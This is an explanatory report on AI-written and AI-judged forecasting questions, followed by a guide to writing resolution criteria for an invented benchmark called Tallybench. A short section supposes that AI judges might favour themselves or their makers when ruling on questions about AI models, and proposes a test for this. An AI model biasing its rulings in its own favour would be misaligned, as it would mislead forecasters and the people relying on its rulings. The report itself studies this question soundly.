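Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch generated questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. For each one, an AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough ideas, and another agent turned each idea into a full question with definitions, dates and resolution criteria. In earlier trials without web access, models produced questions that cited made-up resolution sources or relied on outdated facts, such as whether a space mission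 would fly in 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

Other agents then checked each draft. One decided whether the question was worth forecasting at all. A second looked for ambiguity with a checklist:

- Does every key term have a definition, and every date a year and a time zone?
- Does each threshold make clear whether the exact number counts?
- Could a technicality produce an answer that goes against the spirit of the question?
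- If ten people read the question and its source, would they broadly agree on the outcome?

A third agent tried to open the resolution source and read its current value, because if one agent can't read a page today, another probably won't be able to read it in three months.

A draft was kept only if all three agents gave it the top grade. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 drafts remained, about one in nine. The error rates below therefore apply to heavily filtered questions, not to a model's first drafts.

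Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives the accepted group as 122 questions, but the percentage implies 112.)

### What the AI judges got wrong

Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. Their instructions were to read the criteria extremely literally, list every link and search they used, and point out the weakest step in their argument. The models resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

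An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average even with AI assistance. The expert disagreed with four of the AI rulings, judging that one Yes should have been a No, one No should have been a Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They calculate the estimate as (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), a standard adjustment for small samples.

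The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions, and the AI judges had caught only one of them. By the same method, about 3.9% of the 1,499 questions, or roughly 58, were unsound. Since the judges annulled only five, most of the unsound questions probably received a Yes or No that their criteria couldn't support. The tie-break rule made this worse because the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, and Opus saw only the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

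Gemini often accepted snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. In January, Gemini opened the current page, found a "last updated" date inside that period, and resolved the question on that basis. Depending on its prompt, Opus either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right months.

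Resolving a question as No often requires evidence that something didn't happen. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the United States didn't attack Greenland, because everyone would have heard about an attack. It is much weaker evidence on whether officials added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, a question the Gemini agents got wrong.

Most of the agents that Bosse and colleagues tried also struggled with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDFs. These problems matter for questions about AI because scores tend to appear on interactive leaderboards or deep inside a company's technical report. The agents dated from early 2026, however, and newer ones have probably overcome some of these problems.

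### Comparison with Metaculus

Bosse and colleagues compare their rate of 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their questions match or exceed human-written ones. "Match" is safer than "exceed", because the plausible range for their rate reaches 8.4%. Their questions also ran for less than three months, so resolution sources had little time to disappear.

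Two Metaculus tournaments for AI forecasters used similarly short questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, administrators annulled 30 of 327 questions in early 2026, or 9%. They annulled one of the 100 questions that professional forecasters also answered, and 29 of the other 227, or 13%. A split this uneven would very rarely happen by chance. Metaculus doesn't explain the difference, but the professionals had three days and a comment section for each question, so they may have found faults in time for someone to fix them. In the other tournament, held in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus annulled four of the 100 questions given to professionals.

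These comparisons are imperfect, partly because it isn't clear who wrote the tournament questions. But they suggest that AI-written questions, after heavy filtering, are about as sound as the ones Metaculus publishes.

### Clear questions that miss the point

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write questions that are useful as well as clear. Eight models each wrote one sub-question for each of 293 Polymarket questions, to resolve within a 30-day window. The answer to a good sub-question changes people's minds about the main question, so the score depends on how far the main question's Polymarket price moved when the answer became public.

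Even an old model could write clear sub-questions. A separate AI judge could rule on 94% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 91% of those from the much newer GPT-5.4. But only GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored significantly better than picking a moment in the window at random.

Small differences in the criteria had large effects. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Opus generated a question on whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while the one from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The market on the return of the jewels moved when police arrested two people. When prosecutors brought charges four days later, the market price already reflected the news, so DeepSeek's question scored almost nothing. In 84% of the pairs of closely similar questions that both used a numerical threshold,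 the thresholds differed.

### Voting and debating

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis by Tarun Kota from May 2026, tested whether several different AI judges could catch mistakes that a single one makes. It used 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. The judges were GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, although the results tables list GPT-4o in place of GPT-5 Nano. Each judge received the same packet of up to ten web sources and had to answer Yes or No and state its confidence.

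| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then vote | 76.1% |

The three models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 91% accurate.

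In the debate, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. According to the thesis, only 88 of 3,567 answers changed, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The OpenAI model had a net loss of ten correct answers, less than one percentage point, but finished eight points below its score when working alone. Nearly all of that gap must therefore have existed before the models saw each other's arguments. This doesn't fit well with Kota's explanation for the poor result, which is that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The cause may instead be the debate's prompts, which differed from those in the other tests.

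None of the models could abstain, so Kota calculated afterwards what would have happened if people had taken over the doubtful cases. When all three models agreed, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the majority when they split two to one. Accuracy was highest, at 97.9%, on the 563 questions where the models agreed and had above-median confidence.

That would let a site settle 47% of its questions automatically. The majority vote was right only about 69% of the time on the rest, so people would still have to examine those. Kota also chose the confidence threshold using the same data, so the 97.9% needs to be confirmed on new questions.

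### Why a good forecaster may be a poor judge

Kota distinguishes judging how a question resolved from forecasting it. Forecasters estimate the probability of something nobody can know yet, so even an excellent one will often say 60%. A judge has to find out what happened and whether it meets the criteria, and should keep looking if only 60% sure, provided the question is sound and the evidence exists.

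Some habits that help forecasters are harmful in a judge. Forecasters do well to assume that things will mostly stay as they are. For instance, Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. But a judge who makes the same assumption will treat missing evidence as a No. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the evidence packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models ruled No because nothing in it confirmed the rise.

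A judge also has to understand the criteria, even when the facts are easy to find. Another question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model looked for a performer called Star and ruled No.

### Permission to withhold a ruling

Dai and colleagues told the judge in CruxBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decline to rule if sources conflicted, if the answer required inference, or if any doubt remained. It ruled on 2,152 of the 2,344 sub-questions, or 92%. People checked about 20 questions from each of the eight models and found that 96.9% of the Yes or No answers were right.

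That is a good result, but it doesn't show the effect of withholding, because Dai and colleagues didn't also run the judge without the instruction. Comparing their figure with the roughly 95% accuracy of Bosse and colleagues' system wouldn't show it either, because the questions and judges were different.

Dai and colleagues also examined 50 of the withheld rulings. In half, the necessary data were unavailable. For example, some daily revenue figures had appeared on a live dashboard, but news sources had not archived them. In 18%, the event or the official data came outside the question's dates. The remaining 32% depended on things that are hard to observe reliably, such as whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* during a certain period. Two covers are enough to prove a Yes, but a No requires checking every issue.

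On questions like that one, a cautious judge will withhold a verdict more often when the correct answer is No than when it is Yes. If withheld questions go unscored, forecasters get the best score by raising their probability of Yes. CruxBench gives a model zero for each question it wrote that the judge withholds, instead of dropping the question, so a model can't raise its average by writing vague questions.

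Withholding answers to some questions can greatly change an AI system's reported accuracy. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes an experimental bot that proposed answers to Polymarket questions without submitting them. It was about 95% accurate excluding early or ambiguous cases, and about 78% accurate on all markets. UMA doesn't give the share of markets excluded, but these figures imply that it was at least about 18%, even if the bot got all of those markets wrong. If it got half of them right, the share was about 38%. Waiting is sensible when an event hasn't happened yet, but a site that adopted the bot would still need somebody to settle the excluded markets.

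### When the official answer is in doubt

Most of these studies score an AI judge by comparing its ruling with someone else's. This is reasonable for football results but much less so for disputed markets. Wen and colleagues had five models rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, using only information from before the token holders' final decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official ruling most often, in 89.6% of cases, and an OpenAI search model agreed in 71.4%.

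In the market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, many traders thought the official ruling of No was wrong, but a model that answered Yes would be marked as mistaken. Suppose 10% of the official rulings in such a set are wrong. A model that agrees with 89.6% of the rulings could be right 99.6% of the time, if it disagrees with every wrong ruling, or only 79.6% of the time, if it agrees with every wrong one. Asking the model again doesn't narrow this range, because a model can repeat a wrong answer. Qwen Max, another of the five, gave the same answer three times in a row on 96% of the markets.

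Measured accuracy also depends on which questions are tested. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a test that used only Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. According to Kota, the system was right on 99.7% of sports questions and about 84% of political ones. Large markets get more news coverage, which makes them easier to judge, but they also attract more disputes, so it is unclear whether the restriction raised or lowered overall accuracy.

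### Where the AI questions went

Very few of the tested questions concern AI. None of the 12 topic groups in Bosse and colleagues' set is about it. In Kota's set, the weighted vote was right on six of the ten questions about science and technology, 29 of the 50 about companies, and 93% of those about sports. Ten questions are too few to establish an error rate, but these results give no reason to expect that a judge's accuracy on sports will carry over to AI benchmarks.

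Researchers sometimes remove AI questions because they are hard to judge. Gu and colleagues dropped Kalshi's market "What will be the top AI model this month?" from their betting experiment. Its rule paid out if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but did not name a leaderboard. Gu and colleagues were right to exclude it from a test of forecasting, since the answer depended on which ranking Kalshi chose. But leaving such questions out of a test of AI judges will make the judges look more reliable than they would be on a real site.

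### Judging oneself or one's maker

The same Kalshi contract shows how a conflict of interest could arise. A Claude model judging it would have had to choose a leaderboard, and that choice could have decided whether Claude won. None of the studies described here tests whether models favour themselves or their makers when judging such questions.

In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main judge and the most accurate forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. The forecasts came before the rulings, so Gemini couldn't copy the answers, but it might misread a question in the same way both times. The human audit found two wrong Yes or No rulings per 100 questions. Suppose that on each of these Gemini had forecast 10% and GPT-5 30%, and that the judge ruled No when the answer was Yes. Each mistake would shift the difference between their scores on that question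 by 0.40 in Gemini's favour. Averaged over all the questions, these mistakes would add 0.008 to Gemini's lead, about half of its total, so shared misreadings could exaggerate the lead but probably don't explain all of it.

In CruxBench, a Claude model was able to rule on 95.2% of the questions written by another Claude model, its highest rate for any writer. The rate for questions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo was only slightly lower, at 93.9%, so there is little sign of favouritism. However, no judge from another company ruled on the same questions.

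A fairly simple direct test would be to give AI judges from several companies the same borderline questions about AI models, swap the company names in half of the copies, and see whether the rulings change with the names.

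## How to write resolution criteria for an AI benchmark

Two careful judges could easily give opposite rulings on the question "Will an AI pass 90% on benchmark X by the end of 2027?", even though it contains a number and a date. To see what it lacks, suppose benchmark X is Tallybench, a set of 400 bookkeeping tasks maintained by the Tally Institute (both are invented). The institute has published 100 tasks and keeps the other 300 private. Version 2.1 is current, the best score so far is 71%, and the question opens on 11 January 2027.

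### Adding the clauses one at a time

The writer should start by naming the version and the tasks, as in "the 300 private tasks of Tallybench version 2.1". Otherwise the judge may have to choose between versions, or accept a score on whichever tasks somebody managed to run. A system that solved 262 of 290 tasks would score 90.3%, but only 87.3% if the ten untested tasks counted as unsolved. Counting them as unsolved penalizes a system for tasks it was never given, but it prevents an evaluator from reaching 90% by leaving out hard ones.

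Who runs the test matters too, because developers and outside evaluators have reported very different scores for the same model. If only an outside evaluator's results count, a developer can't resolve the question by publishing its own score. But the evaluator may be slow, or may never test a particular model.

One clause can cover attempts, tools, harness and spending. The easiest method is to adopt the institute's launch-day standard settings and write them out: its own harness, one attempt per task, no internet access and at most $20 of computation per task. AI Digest's 2026 question on METR's time horizon, as Manifold reproduces it, takes a more principled approach by barring any systematic advantage over the people who took the test, such as internet access they didn't have, and tying spending to human wages. A flat spending limit is cruder, but a judge can check it in a minute.

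The clause also has to cover repeated runs. Suppose a system has an independent 88% chance of solving each of the 300 tasks. It would score at least 90% in about 16% of full runs, but an evaluator who ran the test five times and published only the best result would report at least 90% about 59% of the time. Averaging all the published runs removes most of that advantage, unless the evaluator withholds the low-scoring ones.

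Whether unreleased models should count depends on what readers want to know. A business deciding whether to hire a bookkeeper needs a product it can buy, so a question written for it should count only released models. The Tallybench question counts any system the institute has tested, which suits readers who are tracking what AI can do.

Rounding can change how a question resolves when a score is close to the threshold. A system that solves 269 of 300 tasks scores 89.67%, which a leaderboard in whole numbers would show as 90%. The word "pass" is also unclear, because it may or may not include a score equal to the threshold. Metaculus required more than 85% on FrontierMath, whereas the criteria for *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score on the FrontierMath benchmark?* accept exactly 85%, so a score of exactly 85% could produce a No on Metaculus and a Yes on the other site.

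Unlike a yes-or-no question, a question with ranges needs a rule for scores that fall on a boundary. Manifold's market on RE-Bench puts a score of 0.80 in the range from 0.8 to 1.0, not the one below. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* uses the same rule and gives 3% as its example. But that market replaced an earlier one whose ranges AI progress had outpaced, and its lowest range runs from 0% to 35%, so 3% is no longer a boundary. The outdated example did no harm, but it shows why text copied from an earlier question needs proofreading.

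The writer must also decide whether a result counts by the date of the test or the date of publication. The test date is closer to what most people care about, but outsiders often can't verify it. The Tallybench question uses the publication date. If the institute takes about six weeks to test a new model, systems released after mid-November will probably miss the deadline, and the background text should warn forecasters of this. For sources that update irregularly, Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* uses the first update published after a given date. This avoids arguments about what the source would have shown on a day when it published nothing.

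Readers can disagree about when a day ends. AI Futures Project announced that the 2026 survey would close on 25 January, "end of day anywhere on Earth". By convention this means UTC−12, the last time zone to finish the day. One reader took it to mean UTC+12, and another replied that it was technically UTC+14, which would have closed the survey 26 hours earlier than the convention does. Metaculus assumes UTC if a question names no time zone, but question writers can easily name one.

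The organisers should save copies of the leaderboard. A live page shows only its current contents, and the judge may need to know what it showed on 31 December.

### When the benchmark changes or disappears

The remaining clauses deal with superseded criteria. A workable rule has four steps, taken in this order:

1. Use the old measure for as long as its maintainers report new scores on it.
2. If they stop, use a successor named in the question, provided it passes a stated test of comparability.
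3. If no successor passes, refer the question to a named judge.
4. If the judge can't reach a confident answer, annul the question.

For Tallybench, the named successor is the institute's next version. It passes if at least five systems have scores on both versions, at least two of them scored above 80% on version 2.1, and no system's two scores differ by more than three percentage points. High scorers are required because two versions can give weak systems similar scores but give different scores near the threshold, for instance if the old version contained faulty tasks that nobody could solve.

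| Step | Cost in clarity | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Old measure | Almost none | Fewer people may care about the score once researchers move on |
| Comparable successor | Forecasters must follow two tests | The threshold may shift by up to three points |
| Named judge | Forecasters must predict a person's decision | Small, if the judge is well informed |
| Annulment | None once announced | No answer, and nobody's forecast is scored |
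| Defaulting to No instead | None | A No may mean only that testing stopped |

Defaulting to No always gives an answer and needs no judge, but it can make AI progress look slower than it was to someone who later looks up the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some system reaches the required level during the year, and an independent 40% chance that the institute stops testing before it can show this. The right forecast is then 30%. Across 20 such questions, AI would reach the required level in about ten, but only about six would resolve Yes.

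Annulling the eight questions whose tests stopped would leave about six Yeses out of 12, which is the correct rate. This works only if the tests stopped for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Maintainers often retire a benchmark because AI has nearly solved it. In that case, most of the annulled questions would have resolved Yes, and the remaining questions would again understate progress. This is the best reason to try having a judge resolve a question before annulling it.

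A default to No makes more sense when the question is about publication itself, such as whether a company will issue a promised safety report. If the company shuts down its website without issuing one, No is the correct resolution.

### The finished question

> **Will an AI system have a published score of at least 90% on Tallybench 2.1 by 31 December 2027?**
>
> 1. This question resolves Yes if the Tally Institute publishes a score of at least 90% for any AI system on the 300 private tasks of Tallybench version 2.1 between 00:00 UTC on 11 January 2027 and 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. If version 2.1 is still in use at the deadline and no score has qualified, the question resolves No.
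> 2. The institute must have run the test itself under its standard settings of 11 January 2027: its own harness, one attempt per task, no internet access, no human help and at most $20 of computation per task. Unreleased systems count.
> 3. Untested tasks count as unsolved. If the institute publishes several full runs of one system, their average counts. The exact score counts unless the institute publishes only a rounded one.
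> 4. A score doesn't count if the institute withdraws it or lowers it below 90% within 30 days of publishing it.
> 5. If the institute removes up to 30 faulty tasks in total, the 90% threshold applies to the remaining tasks.
> 6. Version 2.1 is no longer in use if the institute removes more than 30 tasks, announces that it will test no more systems on this version, or publishes no new score on it for 120 days. The institute's next version then replaces it, with the same threshold, settings and deadline, if all of these conditions are met by the deadline:
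>    - At least five systems have scores on both versions.
>    - At least two of those systems scored above 80% on version 2.1.
>    - No system's two scores differ by more than three percentage points.
> 7. If the next version doesn't meet those conditions, Judge A, or Judge B if A is unavailable, decides by 31 January 2028 whether any system that existed at the deadline would have scored at least 90% on version 2.1 under these rules. The judge also settles anything these clauses don't cover, publishes written reasons, and annuls the question if less than 80% sure of either answer.
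> 8. The source is the public Tallybench leaderboard. The organisers save a copy at launch, on the first of each month and at the deadline.

A real question would use names instead of the letters A and B, and neither judge would have a forecast on it. The question can also resolve Yes through a score on the institute's next version or through a judge's ruling, which doesn't require a published score. The title omits both, which seems acceptable because a longer title would confuse more people than it helped.

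### Four possible endings

*The institute releases a new version.* In June it publishes version 3 and stops testing systems on version 2.1. Six systems have scores on both versions, three of them above 80% on the old one, and no system's two scores differ by more than two points. Version 3 therefore replaces version 2.1, and when a system scores 91% on it in November, the question resolves Yes. That system might have scored only 89% on version 2.1, but the writer accepted that risk of error so that the question could still be resolved. If the largest difference had been five points, Judge A would have decided. If the institute had kept testing new systems on both versions, only the version 2.1 score would have counted.

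*Only the developer reports a score.* A company announces on 10 December that its new model scored 93% in its own tests. The institute confirms this in January 2028 with a score of 92%. The question resolves No, although a system capable of 90% almost certainly existed by the deadline. A writer who wants to avoid this can accept results published by the end of March for systems announced by December, but then the question cannot resolve No until April. In its 2026 question on METR, AI Digest leaves late results to the judge and suggests checking that the harness was available within the year.

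*Some tasks prove faulty.* In March a system solves 252 of the 300 tasks, or 84%. In August the institute finds that 24 tasks are impossible, removes them and republishes the score as 252 out of 276, or 91.3%. If that score stands for 30 days, the question resolves Yes, even though the system has solved no new tasks since March. This is a strange way to reach a Yes, but the first score counted the impossible tasks against the system. Without clause 5, a system would have had to solve 270 of the 276 working tasks, or 97.8%.

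*The institute withdraws the benchmark.* In October someone leaks the answers and the institute shuts Tallybench down, with the best score at 86%. Two companies release stronger models in December, but nobody can test them on the benchmark. Judge A thinks there is a 65% chance that one of them would have reached 90%, which isn't confident enough to rule Yes or No, so the question is void. If the best score had been 60% and no important new models had come out since, the judge could have confidently ruled No. A default to No would have resolved the question as No in both cases.

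These rules still have gaps. For example, the institute could split version 3 into an easy test and a hard one, and clause 6 doesn't specify which is the successor. Under clause 7, the judge decides, which is better than trying to list every possible reorganisation in advance.

### Running the question and reporting the forecast

Good criteria don't help much if nobody looks after the question once it is open. The organisers should do the following:

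- Check on launch day that the answer isn't already known. Two people should search separately, including in recent technical reports, and the background text should give the current record with its date.
- Timestamp every forecast, and log every change to the page. Analysts can then separate forecasts made before a major announcement from those made after it, as AI Futures Project did for OpenAI's o3.
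- Fix unclear wording early. Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that hasn't been open for long, or to add missing detail that doesn't substantially change the meaning. Later on, a clarification can damage the scores of people who relied on the original wording.
- Stop taking forecasts as soon as the criteria appear to be met, even if the ruling has to wait. On Tallybench, forecasting would stop when a qualifying score appeared and reopen if the institute withdrew that score within 30 days.
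- Publish each ruling with the clause applied, a saved copy of the evidence and the reasons. Any later correction should be visible, like the note that Epoch AI added when the OSWorld result changed.
- Report accuracy with and without disputed questions. If the conclusion changes, readers should know that it depends on a ruling.
- Show the criteria beside any quoted median, with the date and the number of forecasters.

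The last item needs only one sentence. "On 1 June, 85 forecasters gave a median 35% chance that the Tally Institute would publish a score of 90% or more on Tallybench 2.1 by the end of 2027" is clumsy but close to the criteria. "Forecasters see a 35% chance that AI will master bookkeeping this year" is a different claim that the forecasters weren't asked about.

Some forecasters want questions to close retroactively, at a time before the event, so that they don't lose points for the unused days. Metaculus allows this only if the outcome doesn't depend on when the event happens. A question on whether a rocket launch with an unknown date will succeed can close this way, but one on whether something will happen *by* a date can't. Metaculus ignores retroactive-closing clauses that break this rule, including those copied from old questions.

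### Where the published advice disagrees

Published guides to drafting questions consistently recommend defined terms, a named source and a fixed date. Metaculus' *Question Template* also has separate places for a primary source, a secondary source and a sentence on ambiguous outcomes. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who give questions to AI forecasters, also recommends putting the deadline in the question itself, because people copy questions into spreadsheets without the accompanying details.

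Advice differs most on how closely to tie a question to its source. FutureSearch advises writers to name the document or announcement that would prove the event happened. Metaculus tells moderators in its *Question Approval Checklist* to assume that a question is about the true answer, with the source as a way of finding it, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. This fits its policy of replacing obsolete sources. The Tallybench rule is stricter because it keeps the old measure until the institute stops using it. This protects forecasters from an unexpected substitution but could leave them forecasting a score that no longer interests anyone.

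In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim suggests that "the best published estimate" may be a more robust criterion than the number from a particular source, though he admits that someone may have to arbitrate. That is good advice for death tolls, where several agencies estimate the same quantity, but worse for AI benchmarks, where the "best" estimate could mean the most careful one or the highest one, and the two may differ by 20 points.

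Writers also get conflicting advice on thresholds, which should depend on the purpose of the question. Bosse and colleagues told their drafting agents to aim for a forecast between 30% and 70%, and to change the number in the original question if necessary. This suits their purpose of comparing AI forecasters, since a question that everyone answers with 2% reveals little about skill. On Tallybench, it might mean replacing a threshold score of 90% with 84%. But an employer may have good reasons to care about a score of 90%, and a government worried about a dangerous capability may learn more from a well-founded forecast of 3% than from one near 50% about something milder.

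The same agents had instructions to always include a start date and to avoid relying on reports that might never appear. For example, a question might depend on a consultancy publishing a figure for global AI investment by December, but the consultancy might publish no report, leave out that figure, or publish it the following spring.

In its checklist, Metaculus warns against questions that depend on somebody using particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined, because people under pressure choose vague language. FutureSearch gives "Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent determination by May 2027?" as a good example of a question with a clear date. The date is clear, but Anthropic no longer numbers its thresholds this way, so the answer could depend entirely on what the full criteria accept as "equivalent".

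Advice on how long a ruling should take tends to be optimistic. Metaculus allows about 15 minutes and Bosse and colleagues asked for 10, but their expert's slowest ruling took about 55. An administrator could settle the Tallybench question in five minutes if the leaderboard still exists. If it doesn't, Judge A might need several days, so a site should accept this question only if the answer matters.

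### The fine print that nobody reads

The finished question has eight clauses, and many forecasters will read only the title. The record of past AI questions suggests that this is a serious objection to detailed criteria. Longer rules also add more terms to dispute, and each clause can take the question further from what people wanted to know. An example in Astral Codex Ten starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" and ends with a threshold in a newspaper's tracker of approval ratings. The final version is much easier to resolve, but an unpopular Congress might have done a good job.

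Manheim gives a similar example about gun control. A writer could ask whether Democrats will pass a particular bill, H.R.2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The wording is clear, but the answer would be No if Congress passed the same measure as part of another bill. Manheim prefers a question about any such bill that limits or bans "straw purchases", in which one person buys a gun for another. That version is harder to resolve, and Manheim concedes that it is worse under Metaculus's current system, but its borderline cases at least concern gun control.

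Writers can avoid some of the problem. Metaculus advises moderators to make the headline neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria, and to remove any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. By that standard, writers could drop the Tallybench spending limit if the institute's standard settings already include one. They can also try a draft on a few people before launch and read their explanations. FutureSearch recommends this check with AI forecasters, and considers the criteria too loose if the forecasters reason about what the question means instead of what will happen. If people never mention the clause about who runs the test, they probably haven't noticed it, and it may belong in the title.

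However, shortening can go too far. Cutting the successor clause would make the question easier to read but leave forecasters guessing what happens if version 3 appears. FutureSearch, discussing questions copied from prediction markets, calls paraphrased fine print the most common reason for a forecast to differ from the market price "for the wrong reason". A short summary can sit above the full rules, but it shouldn't replace them.

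A precise question that has drifted from what the organisers wanted to know is harder to fix by editing, so it is better to pair it with one that judges resolve. Alongside the Tallybench question, the organisers could ask: "By 31 December 2027, will a majority of three named accountants agree that an AI system can keep a small firm's books for a month with no more errors than a qualified bookkeeper?" The accountants would need the usual safeguards for judges, and forecasters would have to predict the accountants' standards, but the question is easier to understand than one with eight clauses.

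The two forecasts are more informative together. Suppose forecasters give the Tallybench question a 60% chance and the accountants' question 20%. Together, these imply at least a 40% chance that an AI reaches 90% on the benchmark without convincing the accountants. If the Tallybench question then resolves Yes and the accountants' question No, the organisers learn that an AI can score 90% on Tallybench without being able to do the job.

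Pairing questions takes more of everyone's time, and on a site where a question attracts 15 people, few may answer both. If different people answer each question, the comparison is unreliable because the gap between the forecasts could reflect who took part. For a minor benchmark, the precise question alone is probably enough, as long as nobody quotes its median as a forecast about bookkeepers.
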